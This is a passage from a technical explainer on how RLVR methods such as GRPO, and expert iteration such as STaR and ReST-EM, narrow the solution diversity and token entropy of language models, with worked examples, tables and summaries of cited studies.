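| 89% | 79% | 10% | 7.7 : 1 | 0.074 | 31 : 1 |
| 95% | 87% | 8% | 11 : 1 | 0.040 | 70 : 1 |
| 98.7% | 94% | 4.5% | 21 : 1 | 0.012 | 270 : 1 |

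Route B's probability first rises, to about 12% at 70% accuracy, because the wrong answer loses probability to both correct ones. It then declines, falling below its initial 10% when accuracy passes 90%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path, but doesn't change the path itself when groups are large.

In the last column, the 60% is split among sixty different wrong answers at 1% each, which is closer to how models make mistakes. The imbalance is then much worse, because each wrong answer is so rare that its logit barely moves. Nearly all the improvement comes from raising the logits of A and B, which favours A. B hardly rises before it starts to fall.

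The result also depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose route A consists of thirty different texts and route B of ten, and each text has a probability of 1% and its own logit. Every logit then receives the same update, and the ratio of A's probability to B's stays at 3 to 1. But a language model writes token by token. Where the two routes diverge, all thirty of A's texts depend on the same logit, the one for A's next token, so the route behaves like a single answer with a probability of 30%. This fits Zhou and Li's finding that most of the probability shift in Countdown happened at the start of a solution.

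Sinha and colleagues tested a case of this kind on a grid, where an agent could move to either of two end points with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to the first and seven to the second, so the first was easier to reach. Under GRPO with an entropy bonus, the agent found both early in training, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the first.

The factor pᵢ can temporarily favour the worse of two methods. Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time and succeeds with it in 80% of cases, while it uses method B 20% of the time and succeeds in 95%. The other 20% of its attempts fail. Average accuracy is 67%, so the advantages are 0.13 for A and 0.28 for B. Multiplied by the probabilities, they become 0.078 and 0.056, so A's share grows relative to that of B, the more reliable method. Later, as failures become rarer and average accuracy rises above 80%, A's advantage turns negative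 and the trend reverses. This correction only works if the model still uses B often enough for it to appear in the training samples.

### What finite samples add

The calculation so far uses the exact average over all possible rollouts. A real group contains perhaps eight or sixteen rollouts, so which answers it includes depends on chance.

Chance alone can make one correct answer dominate, even when all the correct answers start out equally likely. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They gave the three equal starting probabilities and ran 300 updates with each of five random seeds. In every run, one of the three came to dominate. It was the first output in three runs, and each of the others in one. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the output that started out most likely dominated in all five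 runs.

The process has been compared to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the eventual share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Early luck leaves a permanent imbalance, but one colour rarely takes over completely. The comparison is loose, because the policy gradient increases an answer's share among the correct answers when that answer is already ahead, whereas the urn keeps each colour's expected share constant.

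Noise can reduce variety even without such a push. The simplest example in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a model that repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered samples. Each update is zero on average. But suppose two answers start at 50% each, and sampling noise moves one to 60% and the other to 40%, with either equally likely to gain. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, while entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. The next samples come from the shifted model, so these reductions in entropy accumulate.

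In their reinforcement learning experiments, Huang and colleagues found that entropy fell more slowly with advantage estimates, which reduce the noise in each update. This supports their account, although advantage estimates also change other features of training. Their theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, meaning that its graph curves downward. For two answers with one logit each, this holds only until the more likely answer reaches a probability of about 82%, so the theorem covers the beginning of the narrowing better than the end.

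Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, study a policy that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. They state that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, training will with probability 1 end with the policy putting all its probability on a single good option. The theorem covers both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with no baseline.

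The published proof has a gap. Let u be the leader's gain on a rival in one update, measured as a log-ratio. The proof shows that the average of e^u is above 1, but this doesn't imply its conclusion that the average of e^(−u) is below 1. For example, if u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, both averages are about 1.54.

The gap affects REINFORCE in particular. With two options, both good, the log-ratio of their probabilities has no drift, and a bounded random process like this keeps returning to zero. One option dominates most of the time, but which one dominates keeps changing. GRPO avoids this case because it makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal. For GRPO, the theorem's conclusion also agrees with the simulations by Lochab and colleagues.

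Finite groups do more lasting harm once an answer becomes too rare to sample. The chance that a group of K rollouts contains an answer of probability p is given by the pass@k formula, and is close to Kp when p is far below 1/K. With 16 rollouts, an answer at 0.1% appears in 1.6% of groups, or about one in 63. Most training runs never repeat a prompt that many times. Over the eight passes of the ModeBench experiments, an answer that stayed at 0.1% would have had a 12% chance of appearing at least once.

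Lochab and colleagues argue that an unsampled answer also loses probability, because probability shifts to the sampled correct answers. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, showed that this depends on which answers were sampled. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so the logit of an answer absent from the group does not change, and its probability changes only because other logits do. Every unsampled answer, correct or wrong, loses probability if the sampled correct answers were already more probable than the sampled wrong ones, but unsampled answers can gain if the wrong ones were more probable.

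In the worked example, a group of samples without route B would at first raise B's probability slightly, because the single wrong answer, at 60%, is more likely than A, at 30%. Once A became more likely than the wrong answer, a group without B would lower B's probability. If the 60% were instead split among sixty wrong answers at 1% each, such a group would lower B's probability from the first update. The loss of diversity therefore tends to start on prompts that the model already handles well.

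In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the name for this disadvantage of rare answers is selection bias. The analysis there assumes that a developer samples once from the base model, gives a reward of 1 to each correct response in the sample and 0 to everything else, and then trains with a KL penalty until the policy reaches the optimum. That optimum has a simple form:

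new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A correct response outside the sample counts as a failure here, since nobody has checked it. With β = 0.3, the starting policy of the worked example would end with A at 71% and B at 24% if the sample contained both. If it contained A but not B, they would end at 92% and 1%. Sixteen draws would miss B 19% of the time, and A only 0.3% of the time.

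### Does it have to end in collapse?

Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as "inevitable" whenever training maximizes expected reward, and say entropy bonuses and KL penalties only soften or delay it. They attribute collapse to a feedback loop in which the leading answer receives a larger update, which makes it more probable and its next update larger still, so its lead over the others grows exponentially.

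The loop leaves out the advantage, which shrinks as the model improves. In the worked example, the drift of the log-ratio rises from 0.120 to a peak of about 0.143, at an accuracy of roughly 60%, then falls to 0.012 at an accuracy of 98.7%. Late in training, the ratio of A to B grows roughly with the square root of training time, so doubling the ratio takes four times as much training. If the wrong outputs are spread over sixty answers, the ratio grows roughly in proportion to time for most of the run. In both cases the growth is far slower than exponential, and B reaches zero only in the limit of endless training. The theorem by Lochab and colleagues that the drift keeps growing also leaves out the falling advantage of correct answers. In their simulations starting from a ratio of 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the entropy among correct outputs after 300 updates was 32% of its maximum, equivalent to 1.4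 equally likely answers.

A ratio of 70 to 1 is still a severe loss for anyone who wants the second solution, so slower growth is only a partial comfort. A more basic objection is that the drift depends on the update rule. Ordinary gradient ascent limits how far the logits move in one step. An alternative called the natural gradient limits how far the probabilities move. To find its direction, one looks for the logit change v that solves Fv = ∇J, where F is a matrix with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying F by the list of advantages gives pᵢaᵢ in each position, because the advantages average to zero under the policy. The advantages themselves are therefore a solution, and the factor pᵢ disappears:

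d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = aᵢ − aⱼ = rᵢ − rⱼ

Two equally rewarded answers now keep their proportions. At 89% accuracy, the model in the worked example would give A 67% of the time and B 22%, still a ratio of 3 to 1. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the log-ratio as changing in line with the difference in reward. That describes the natural gradient, which would keep the ratio between equally good answers fixed, but it does not match the formula in their theorem.

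Huang and colleagues derived a similar result differently, by finding the distribution that best trades off expected reward against distance from the current policy. This distribution multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded responses by the same factor. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal step from the worked example's starting point raises A from 30% to 47% and B from 10% to 16%. Exact filtering of a model's own outputs also preserves the proportions between equally rewarded responses.

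Gai and colleagues call the second effect reinforcement bias. They show that if training has access to every correct answer, each one gains in proportion to its probability under the base model. When A goes from 30% to 71% and B from 10% to 24%, A gains 41 points and B gains 14, but A remains about three times as likely as B. This effect alone therefore does not narrow the choice among correct answers, and in their setting only selection bias does.

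A KL penalty also changes the outcome of training. Dang and colleagues proved that if REINFORCE with such a penalty converges, the good options end up in the same proportions as they started. Fan and colleagues showed that with unlimited samples and a KL penalty, no correct answer ends with a lower probability than it had under the reference model. These results contradict the claim that collapse is inevitable regardless of regularization. However, the penalty preserves the base model's diversity without adding to it.

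In practice the penalty may be too weak to reach the proportions that the theorem predicts. In the worked example, with GRPO's normalized advantages and the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty pulls the ratio back with about one sixteenth of the force that pushes it away when accuracy is 89%, and about one twelfth when accuracy is 98.7%. A run that stopped at either point would still be far from those proportions, and many runs use no penalty.

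Large language models follow neither of the two idealized rules. Their logits come from shared parameters, and developers usually train them with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. In a small simulation by Fan and colleagues, AdamW and momentum generally sped up the concentration. The ModeBench measurements on real models also suggest concentration, but they cannot separate drift from sampling noise or from real differences in how reliably a model carries out each route.

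In Zhou and Li's problem about cookies, the approach of working backwards made up 17% of the base model's correct solutions, but it later disappeared. An approach that common would appear in about three quarters of groups of eight, so its decline can hardly have begun because sampling happened to miss it. Either the drift towards the more common approach or a lower success rate must have made it less common first.

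### How one prompt affects another

The analysis so far treats each prompt separately, as if every prompt had its own list of logits. In a language model, all prompts share the same parameters. If an update on prompt q raises the logit f of output o with step size η, the logit of output o′ on another prompt q′ changes by approximately

Δf(q′, o′) ≈ η ∇f(q′, o′) · ∇f(q, o)

The dot product measures how far the two logits depend on the same parameters in the same direction. It will tend to be large and positive for substitution on two algebra problems that both suit that method, so rewarding substitution on one makes it more likely on the other. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling and argue that it spreads the narrowing from prompts where the model already favours one method to related prompts that may need a different one.

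One test of the idea used a small classifier that assigned one of four labels, Cat, Dog, Persian or Siamese, to an input described by four numbers. It was trained for 500 steps on a single input representing a Persian cat, for which both "Cat" and "Persian" earned a reward. In every setting, one of the two correct labels eventually came to dominate, and chance early in training determined which. Larger groups delayed this but did not prevent it, and normalized advantages slowed it compared with raw rewards.

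They then checked how the same training affected the classifier's output for an input representing a Siamese cat, which was not in the training data. The probability of the label "Siamese" fell, and it fell faster when this input shared more features with the training input. It also fell faster when the groups were larger, even though larger groups preserved the alternatives on the training prompt for longer.

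The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. "Siamese" was a wrong answer for the Persian input, so training lowered that label's probability whenever it was sampled, which happened more often in larger groups. This ordinary penalty may have carried over to the similar Siamese input and caused the fall there. A cleaner test would track an answer that is correct for both inputs but rarely sampled on the first.

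Sharing parameters across prompts can also keep a rare method from being lost. Suppose a method has a probability of 0.1% on each of 1,000 related prompts. A group of 16 rollouts on any one prompt will almost always miss it, but one pass through all 1,000 produces about 16 examples, and each success raises the method's probability on the other prompts too. Solutions specific to one problem, such as a particular valid colouring of one graph, are therefore most at risk from the sampling threshold. A general technique has many more chances to be sampled, but it also competes on every one of those prompts with whichever method the model already prefers.

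## Why does token entropy fall during training?

In most RLVR runs, token entropy drops steeply near the start. Part of the drop happens because the model concentrates on a few correct answers, and part because mistakes disappear. An explanation therefore has to cover every token that training makes more or less likely.

### Which updates lower entropy

Take a single position in a response. Raising the logit of a token that the model already favours makes the distribution more lopsided, and entropy falls. Raising the logit of a rare token evens the distribution out, and entropy rises. Differentiating the entropy formula gives the rate for a token with logit θᵢ and probability pᵢ:

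∂H/∂θᵢ = −pᵢ(log pᵢ + H)

Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position in nats, and raises entropy if it is below. When H is 0.325, for example, the threshold is about 72%.

In a real update all the logits move at once. Adding up their effects gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δθ)

where Cov is the covariance over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is positive when the tokens whose logits rise most are the ones that were already likely. *CE-GPPO* (2025) sets out the algebra line by line. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, made the identity widely known, and credit it to the researcher Jiacai Liu.

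The next step depends on the update rule. The natural gradient moves each logit by the learning rate η times the token's advantage, which gives the version that most papers quote:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

The ordinary policy gradient moves each logit by ηπA, so the covariance becomes Cov(log π, πA). Both versions hold only for small steps and assume that the logits are independent.

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and only one of them leads to a correct answer. The entropy is 0.325 nats.

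| | Likely token is right | Rare token is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages (likely, rare) | +0.1, −0.9 | −0.1, +0.9 |
| Cov(log π, A) | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Cov(log π, πA) | +0.036 | −0.036 |
| Entropy after a natural-gradient step with η = 0.1 | 0.306 | 0.345 |

If the rare token is correct, entropy rises until the two tokens are equally likely, at 0.693 nats, and then falls as the correct token becomes more likely still. Successful training therefore ends in low entropy at a position with one correct token, regardless of which token was more likely at first. If both tokens lead to success equally often, their advantages are zero and the average update does not change the entropy.

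Developers rarely train language models with the natural gradient, because it is slow to compute. The natural gradient and the ordinary policy gradient can change entropy in opposite directions. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and the tokens at 50% and 10% are both correct. Under the natural gradient, Cov(log π, A) is −0.011, so entropy should rise slightly. Under the ordinary policy gradient, Cov(log π, πA) is +0.017, so entropy should fall. The extra factor π gives more weight to the more common of the two correct tokens.

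### A steep early drop and a predicted ceiling

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used four algorithms, including GRPO, and by default no KL penalty. In every run without measures to maintain entropy, it dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

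They found that a simple curve fitted the relation between validation accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but were the same for GRPO and two other algorithms. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum of b − a. For example, if a model has an accuracy of 20% at an entropy of 0.5 and 40% at an entropy of 0.1, then a is 0.37, b is 0.81 and the maximum is 44%. The model gains 20 points as it loses the first four fifths of its entropy, and can gain only four more as it loses the rest.

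For the Qwen2.5 models, the curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. This helps in deciding whether to continue a run, but there is usually little gain left to predict by then. Those 36 steps were 15% of the run, and on average about three quarters of the gain comes in the first twelfth. The exponential shape is also hard to test, because e^H is close to a straight line when H is small.

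A good fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will lie on a smooth curve. The best test is to keep entropy from falling and measure accuracy. When Cui and colleagues did this with methods that restrain high-covariance tokens, average accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO, and they found no relation between the entropy level they imposed and performance. They also say that the law may not be universal and that the ceiling is not an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

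*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Training added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level of 0.37. The model averaged 45.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and finished with an entropy of 0.31, compared with 45.0% and 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. It could therefore learn about as much while keeping most of its entropy. Across the paper's runs, the rank correlation between entropy and single-attempt accuracy was between −0.15 and +0.42 on the mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on a programming benchmark and +0.63 on a test of following instructions.

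Other results are mixed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers have improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy, and treats whether entropy and performance are causally linked as an open question. Entropy does closely track variety of wording. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses, and 0.89 in a check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

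### The covariance in real training runs

Cui and colleagues checked the identity by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each batch for only one update. They treated each whole response as a single action and computed the covariance within each group. The covariance was large early on, when entropy fell fast, then declined but stayed positive. It was also larger on easy prompts, where the model's most likely responses are more often right. They say in their abstract that the covariance matches the entropy changes exactly, but their plot shows two curves with a similar shape.

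Jin and colleagues recorded both versions of the covariance in five training set-ups and compared them with the change in entropy at each step. The rank correlations were generally small. The researchers suggest this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while the runs used AdamW, but they did not test this with a run using the simpler optimizer. Noise may also weaken the correlations, because each step estimates the covariance from a limited sample of responses.

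These results can both be right, because the covariance may explain why entropy drifts downward over hundreds of steps and still predict the next step poorly. The per-token figures that Cui and colleagues report for the first step of a run show that the net drift is small compared with the per-token contributions to it. The average over all tokens was 0.003. The top half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146, and the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. These figures only roughly approximate the covariance in the theory, because they compare each sampled token with the average of the whole batch, whereas the identity compares alternatives at one position.

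Xu and colleagues measured the same imbalance as a flow. They estimated how much each sampled token changes entropy with the expression

−ηA(1 − π)²(log π + H)

and sorted the tokens by sign. The factor (1 − π)² means that a token the model was already sure of counts for almost nothing. The remaining factors give four cases:

| Sampled token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
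| Likely (probability above e^(−H)) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare (probability below e^(−H)) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

During the first 50 steps of their GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the tokens that lower entropy far outweighed those that raise it, and measured entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The estimated net flow then also approached zero. This estimate assumes independent logits, as the covariance identity does, so it is better evidence of the flow's direction than of its exact size.

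### Successes, repeated updates and narrow data

Jin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in entropy to tokens with a positive advantage. They argue that likely tokens are sampled most often, so rewarding sampled tokens makes the likely ones even more likely, while penalizing sampled tokens evens out the distribution. They tested this by training on only the positive or only the negative advantages.

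| Tokens used in training | Final entropy | Accuracy of one attempt | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Advantage of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Advantage of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The difference in entropy is very large, but the argument for it is incomplete. In the two-token example, each time the model samples the 90% token with advantage A, the ordinary gradient widens that token's lead in logits by 0.2A. Each time it samples the 10% token with the same advantage, the lead shrinks by 1.8A. The second change is nine times as large but happens one-ninth as often, so rewarding both tokens equally does not sharpen the distribution on average.

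Something must therefore weaken the rare, large pushes, and clipping is a likely candidate. A rare token soon reaches the limit of 20% above its old probability, which a token at 90% can never reach. When Jin and colleagues removed clipping, final entropy was 0.067 instead of 0.018, which fits this explanation, but most of the collapse remained. AdamW may also limit the effect of a single rare example. The pattern may not hold for every model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training only on advantages of zero or less still raised the average probability of both correct and incorrect responses.

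Their second factor is the number of updates from each batch of rollouts. Final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that repeated updates amplify the collapse, because the policy moves further between batches. But a run with four updates per batch also gets four times as many updates as a run with one, so this comparison can't separate the effect of older data from the effect of more training.

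Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the run with one update per batch a learning rate 2.8 times as high as the run with eight. Entropy fell to nearly zero along almost the same path in both runs, so stale data are not necessary for entropy collapse. Average accuracy was 50.1% with one update and 45.5% with eight, which is another sign that the level of entropy does not determine how well a model performs.

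The third factor is the variety of training problems. Jin and colleagues trained on about 17,000 problems and on subsets of different sizes. Final entropy was 0.118 with the full set and 0.029 with 616 randomly chosen problems. The model probably saw each problem more often in smaller sets, so repetition could explain much of the difference. To separate variety from size, the researchers compared random subsets with equally large subsets of similar problems. The similar problems led to lower entropy at four of the five sizes, but the differences were small, such as 0.024 against 0.029 for 616 problems.

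The model trained on 616 similar problems was about as accurate on a single attempt as the one trained on the full set (45.1% against 44.1%), but its pass@64 was lower (69.6% against 74.4%). The benefit of the other 16,000 problems therefore appeared in pass@64 but not in average accuracy.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

The covariance is positive because a base model tends to be right when it is confident. Training weakens this link. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses were clearly more probable. After GRPO, both were more probable and the gap was narrower, so the model's probabilities were a poorer guide to whether it was right.

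They describe this as worse calibration. Calibration usually means, more strictly, that a model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and a gap between average probabilities cannot establish that. Still, the gap changed along with entropy. A bonus that lowered entropy made the overconfidence worse, and one that raised entropy reduced it. The Llama model also became more confident, while its confidence became a poorer guide to which responses were right. A weaker link between confidence and success should also shrink the covariance, which may be one reason entropy falls more slowly later in a run.

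This loss matters to anyone who uses a model's probabilities to decide which answers to check, because after training a wrong answer may have almost as high a probability as a right one.

### Groups with nothing to learn from

Because GRPO needs groups with mixed rewards, low entropy also affects what the model can learn next. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that g rollouts all get the same reward is

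p^g + (1 − p)^g

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 16 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 8.3% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

With eight rollouts per group, at least half of a prompt's groups carry no signal if the model's success rate on that prompt is at most 8.3% or at least 91.7%. An average over prompts can hide this problem. A model that solves every prompt half the time loses fewer than 1% of its groups, while a model that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the others has the same average accuracy but loses all of them. Low entropy pushes a model towards the second situation, because its attempts at a prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

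Even mixed groups produce smaller gradients on average when the policy is nearly certain. In the two-token example, the average gradient on each logit is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at a split of 90 to 10 and 0.0099 at 99 to 1. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes the general result that entropy limits how large the policy gradient can be. AdamW can partly compensate by enlarging steps when gradients are small, but this also enlarges the noise.

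A model may already be in this condition before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each checkpoint for the same 400 steps of GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

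Longer fine-tuning raised accuracy before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7% and lowered entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. During GRPO, however, the checkpoint with the least fine-tuning reached a peak pass@10 of 80.6%, and the one with the most only 48.1%. In one run, the accuracy of the most fine-tuned checkpoint fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0% accuracy, about 85% of groups would provide no training signal if every prompt were equally hard. The four checkpoints of a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with accuracies between 35% and 41%, far above the threshold, and all peaked between 86% and 89%.

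Picking the most accurate checkpoint, as is usual, would thus have meant starting from the worst one for Qwen. How much worse is less certain, because in a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the least and most fine-tuned Qwen checkpoints scored 59.7% and 55.3% on pass@10 after GRPO, a much smaller gap than the peaks suggest. Aphale and Liu also measured entropy only at the first token of the response, which may be a poor guide to entropy in the rest.

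Groups without signal can keep a model from improving, but they cannot by themselves lower its accuracy from 8.5% to 2%. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum in the optimizer and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, did further harm. The updates from the few mixed groups are another possible cause. The threshold explains why the model recovered so little better than it explains the initial decline.

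### Surges in agent training

Entropy sometimes rises again after falling. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models to act over several turns in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Entropy fell at first, as the models learned the required format for their actions. It then rose sharply and subsided in cycles that continued through training. The pattern appeared with GRPO and a related algorithm, and in more than one family of models.

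Entropy can also rise during training, and one proposed explanation is that failed and successful attempts are similar. In the tasks studied, a failed attempt may share most of its text and format with a successful one, and the model's internal representations of the two overlap heavily. An update that makes the failed attempt less likely then also makes the successful one less likely. Once the most likely responses lose probability, the covariance between log-probability and its change turns negative, and entropy rises. The same identity explains the usual collapse, in which the covariance is positive.

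As the distribution flattens, the attempts become more varied and interfere less with one another. Training can then strengthen the successful ones again, which makes the attempts more alike and creates the conditions for the next surge. In support of this account, Li and colleagues found that the probability of correct and correctly formatted attempts fell during training, and that failed attempts interfered more with the others just before a surge than after it.

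Adding a training term that pushes the representations of correct and incorrect attempts apart steadied training and raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 3 points on each task. With the term, a Llama model that had collapsed to 0% under ordinary GRPO reached 79.7%. These results make interference a credible cause, although the term could also help in other ways.

The surges in entropy did not bring back useful variety. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at different points in training and found that high entropy came with more repeated sentences and more product features that did not appear on the shop's pages. Some of these problems persisted after entropy fell again. Rewards often stalled or dropped during a surge.

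Entropy can also collapse during agent training. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30, and in later versions of the project it exploded or oscillated. Multi-turn training therefore does not determine whether entropy rises or falls, and the outcome can change with the training recipe.

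## What happens in expert iteration and filtered self-distillation?

Expert iteration replaces the policy gradient with ordinary fine-tuning on accepted responses. In the ideal case, this preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, but real runs change them, mostly because the model has few accepted responses to learn from.

### Sample, filter, retrain

The name dates from 2017, when a method called expert iteration used tree search to improve on a model's own choices and then trained the model to imitate the result. Most language-model versions drop the search. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with this loop:

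1. Show the model a few worked examples and let it write reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the responses whose final answer matches the known one.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the kept responses.
4. Answer the questions again with the fine-tuned model, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

After 16 rounds, GPT-J added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy. It had started below 1% on two-digit sums.

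STaR uses greedy decoding, so each question yields one response per round. A question that the model gets wrong adds no training data, and progress stops once the model solves no new ones. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked it to justify that answer, and trained on the justification with the hint removed. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early tests this method produced many more responses with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

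Their own method, ReST-EM, samples many responses to each question and restarts from the base model in every round. They tested it with Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Both pass@1 and pass@k improved, but the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models overfitted to so few problems. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) used the single-round version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, to collect varied reasoning paths for each problem.

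Expert iteration is still in use. *AuXSpec* (2026) used three rounds of it to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write formal specifications for programs. Each attempt could include up to 8 cycles of compiling and repair, or 16 in the last round, and 4,960 of 12,225 attempts passed.

### An exact filter keeps the proportions

If a filter accepts some responses and rejects the rest, the accepted ones follow the model's own distribution, rescaled:

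p(y | accepted) = p(y) / P(accepted)

for every accepted response, and zero for every rejected one. Take the earlier model that gives correct route A 30% of the time, correct route B 10% and a wrong answer 60%. Filtering leaves A with 75% and B with 25%, still a ratio of 3 to 1. A second round changes nothing, because no wrong answers remain to remove. Gradient ascent on the expected reward had taken the same model to 21 to 1 by the time its accuracy reached 98.7%.

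Fine-tuning on filtered samples and policy-gradient training start with similar updates, and Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient. But fine-tuning on a fixed dataset changes each answer's logit in proportion to the gap between the answer's share of the data and its current probability. If 75% of the data gives answer A, the updates to A's logit shrink as its probability approaches 75%. A policy gradient keeps sampling new data from the updated model, so A's share of the data rises along with its probability.

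The length of a round therefore matters. At the start, the gap is 45 percentage points for A and 15 for B, so A gains faster. With small gradient steps, the ratio of A to B climbs to a little over 4 to 1 before it falls back towards 3 to 1. If developers stop early and sample again, the next round starts from the higher ratio. With very short rounds, expert iteration behaves much like a policy gradient.

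Filtering does change the balance between methods that differ in reliability. In an earlier example, a model used method A 60% of the time with 80% success, and method B 20% of the time with 95% success. Accepted responses using A make up 48% of all attempts, and those using B make up 19%, so filtering lowers the ratio of A to B from 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. The policy gradient would at first have shifted the ratio further towards A, the less reliable method.

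### Four accepted responses or sixteen

Exact filtering would require an unlimited supply of accepted responses. A simplified model shows what happens without one. Suppose each round fits the model perfectly to n accepted responses, all drawn independently from the previous model. A solution mode with share q keeps that share on average, but chance moves it up or down with variance q(1 − q)/n. The average of its squared share is then q² + q(1 − q)/n. Summing over all modes gives a simple rule for the diversity score 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …):

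expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × old diversity

| Accepted responses per round (n) | Left after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 42% | 24% |
| 16 | 94% | 82% | 72% |
| 64 | 98% | 95% | 92% |

Population geneticists use the same formula to calculate how likely a small population is to lose a gene variant by chance. In the example of writing 24 as a sum of two primes, suppose 11 + 13 makes up 20% of the correct answers. In this model, an answer never returns once it is absent from the accepted responses. The chance of losing 11 + 13 this way is 41% with four accepted responses, but only 3% with sixteen.

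The leading answer has no built-in advantage here, because each mode keeps its share on average. A mode's chance of eventually taking over therefore equals its starting share. Hard problems lose diversity fastest because n counts only accepted responses. Sixteen attempts yield about four accepted responses at a 25% success rate and about fourteen at 90%.

Removing duplicates slows the loss of diversity. Suppose the correct answers for 24 start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, a diversity of 0.62. After one round with n = 4, expected diversity is 0.465, or 0.52 if a program keeps only one response per mode. Modes missing from the sample still vanish. Removing only identical texts will usually help less, because a common approach also tends to appear in more wordings.

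Restarting from the base model each round would make no difference if fine-tuning reproduced its data perfectly, because the narrowing passes from round to round in the data. In practice, fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way from its starting distribution to that of the data. Suppose it moves the model 80% of the way, and a mode with a 20% share in the base model never appears in the accepted samples. With restarts, that mode has a 4% share after every round. Without them, its share falls to 4%, then 0.8%, then 0.16%.

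The largest difference between real training and the simplified model is probably that all problems share the same parameters. As in RLVR, this lets a general approach survive on one problem because it succeeds on others. STaR therefore doesn't have to lose all its variety in the first round, although the formula implies that it does when n = 1.

### Retraining without a correctness filter

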